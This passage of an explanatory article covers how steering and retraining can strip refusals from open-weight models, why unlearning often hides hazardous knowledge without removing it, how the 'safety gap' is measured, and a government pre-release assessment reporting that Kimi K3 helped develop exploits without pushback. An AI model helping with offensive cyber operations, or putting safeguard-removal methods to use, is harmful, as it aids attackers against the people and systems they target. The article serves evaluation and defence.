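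Even if the training worked, it would mainly protect developers from accidents. An attacker with the weights could still steer directly against refusal or retrain the model. Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering, but *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that this work has focused on attackers who retrain a model on harmful examples. It argues that tests should also cover changes to prompts and changes to internal representations, such as steering.

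Another approach is to remove dangerous knowledge, so that a model without refusals has less to reveal. Current methods don't do this reliably. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined open-weight models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

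### Testing before release

No developer of a current open-weight model appears to have published a pre-release test of how emotion steering changes the model's refusals. Official bodies have paid more attention to the general problem of safeguard removal. In 2025, UK AISI warned that safeguards can be "quickly and cheaply removed" from open-weight models, but it also said these models support research, transparency and competition.

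The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. It also described how developers increasingly combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less harm. A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards from training, which steering can weaken. The full report, published in February 2026, found misuse of open-weight models particularly hard to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*.

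If someone will eventually remove a model's refusals, its developer needs to know what the model can do without them before releasing it. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation FAR.AI, released a toolkit for measuring what they call the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them.

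A small gap between a model's results with and without safeguards doesn't mean the model is safer. Suppose that one model completes 5% of a set of dangerous tasks as released and 60% without safeguards, a gap of 55 points, while another completes 55% as released and 60% without safeguards, a gap of 5. The second model's gap is smaller because its safeguards were doing very little.

Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, resembles the second case in cybersecurity. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it before release and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) four days before the weights were due out. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (The Decoder) reports that the model helped to develop exploits and carry out offensive operations without pushback,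 so an attacker wouldn't need steering to get that help. It also completed a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable simulated network in one of ten attempts, according to *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (TechInformed).

The assessment also found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models on these tasks, but such leads may not last long. UK AISI warned in 2026 that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before comparable capabilities become available without the same safeguards (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026).

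Tests without safeguards show what a determined attacker could get from a model. An app developer can't learn from them, or from public rankings, whether a cheerful character will refuse less often than the original model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, including a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. But a model's score may not apply once a developer has steered it.

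Model developers could help by publishing refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests under a few standard emotion vectors, at strengths that keep the model's output coherent. App developers would still need to test their own vectors, but they would know whether a model's refusals were sensitive to emotion steering before building a character on that model.
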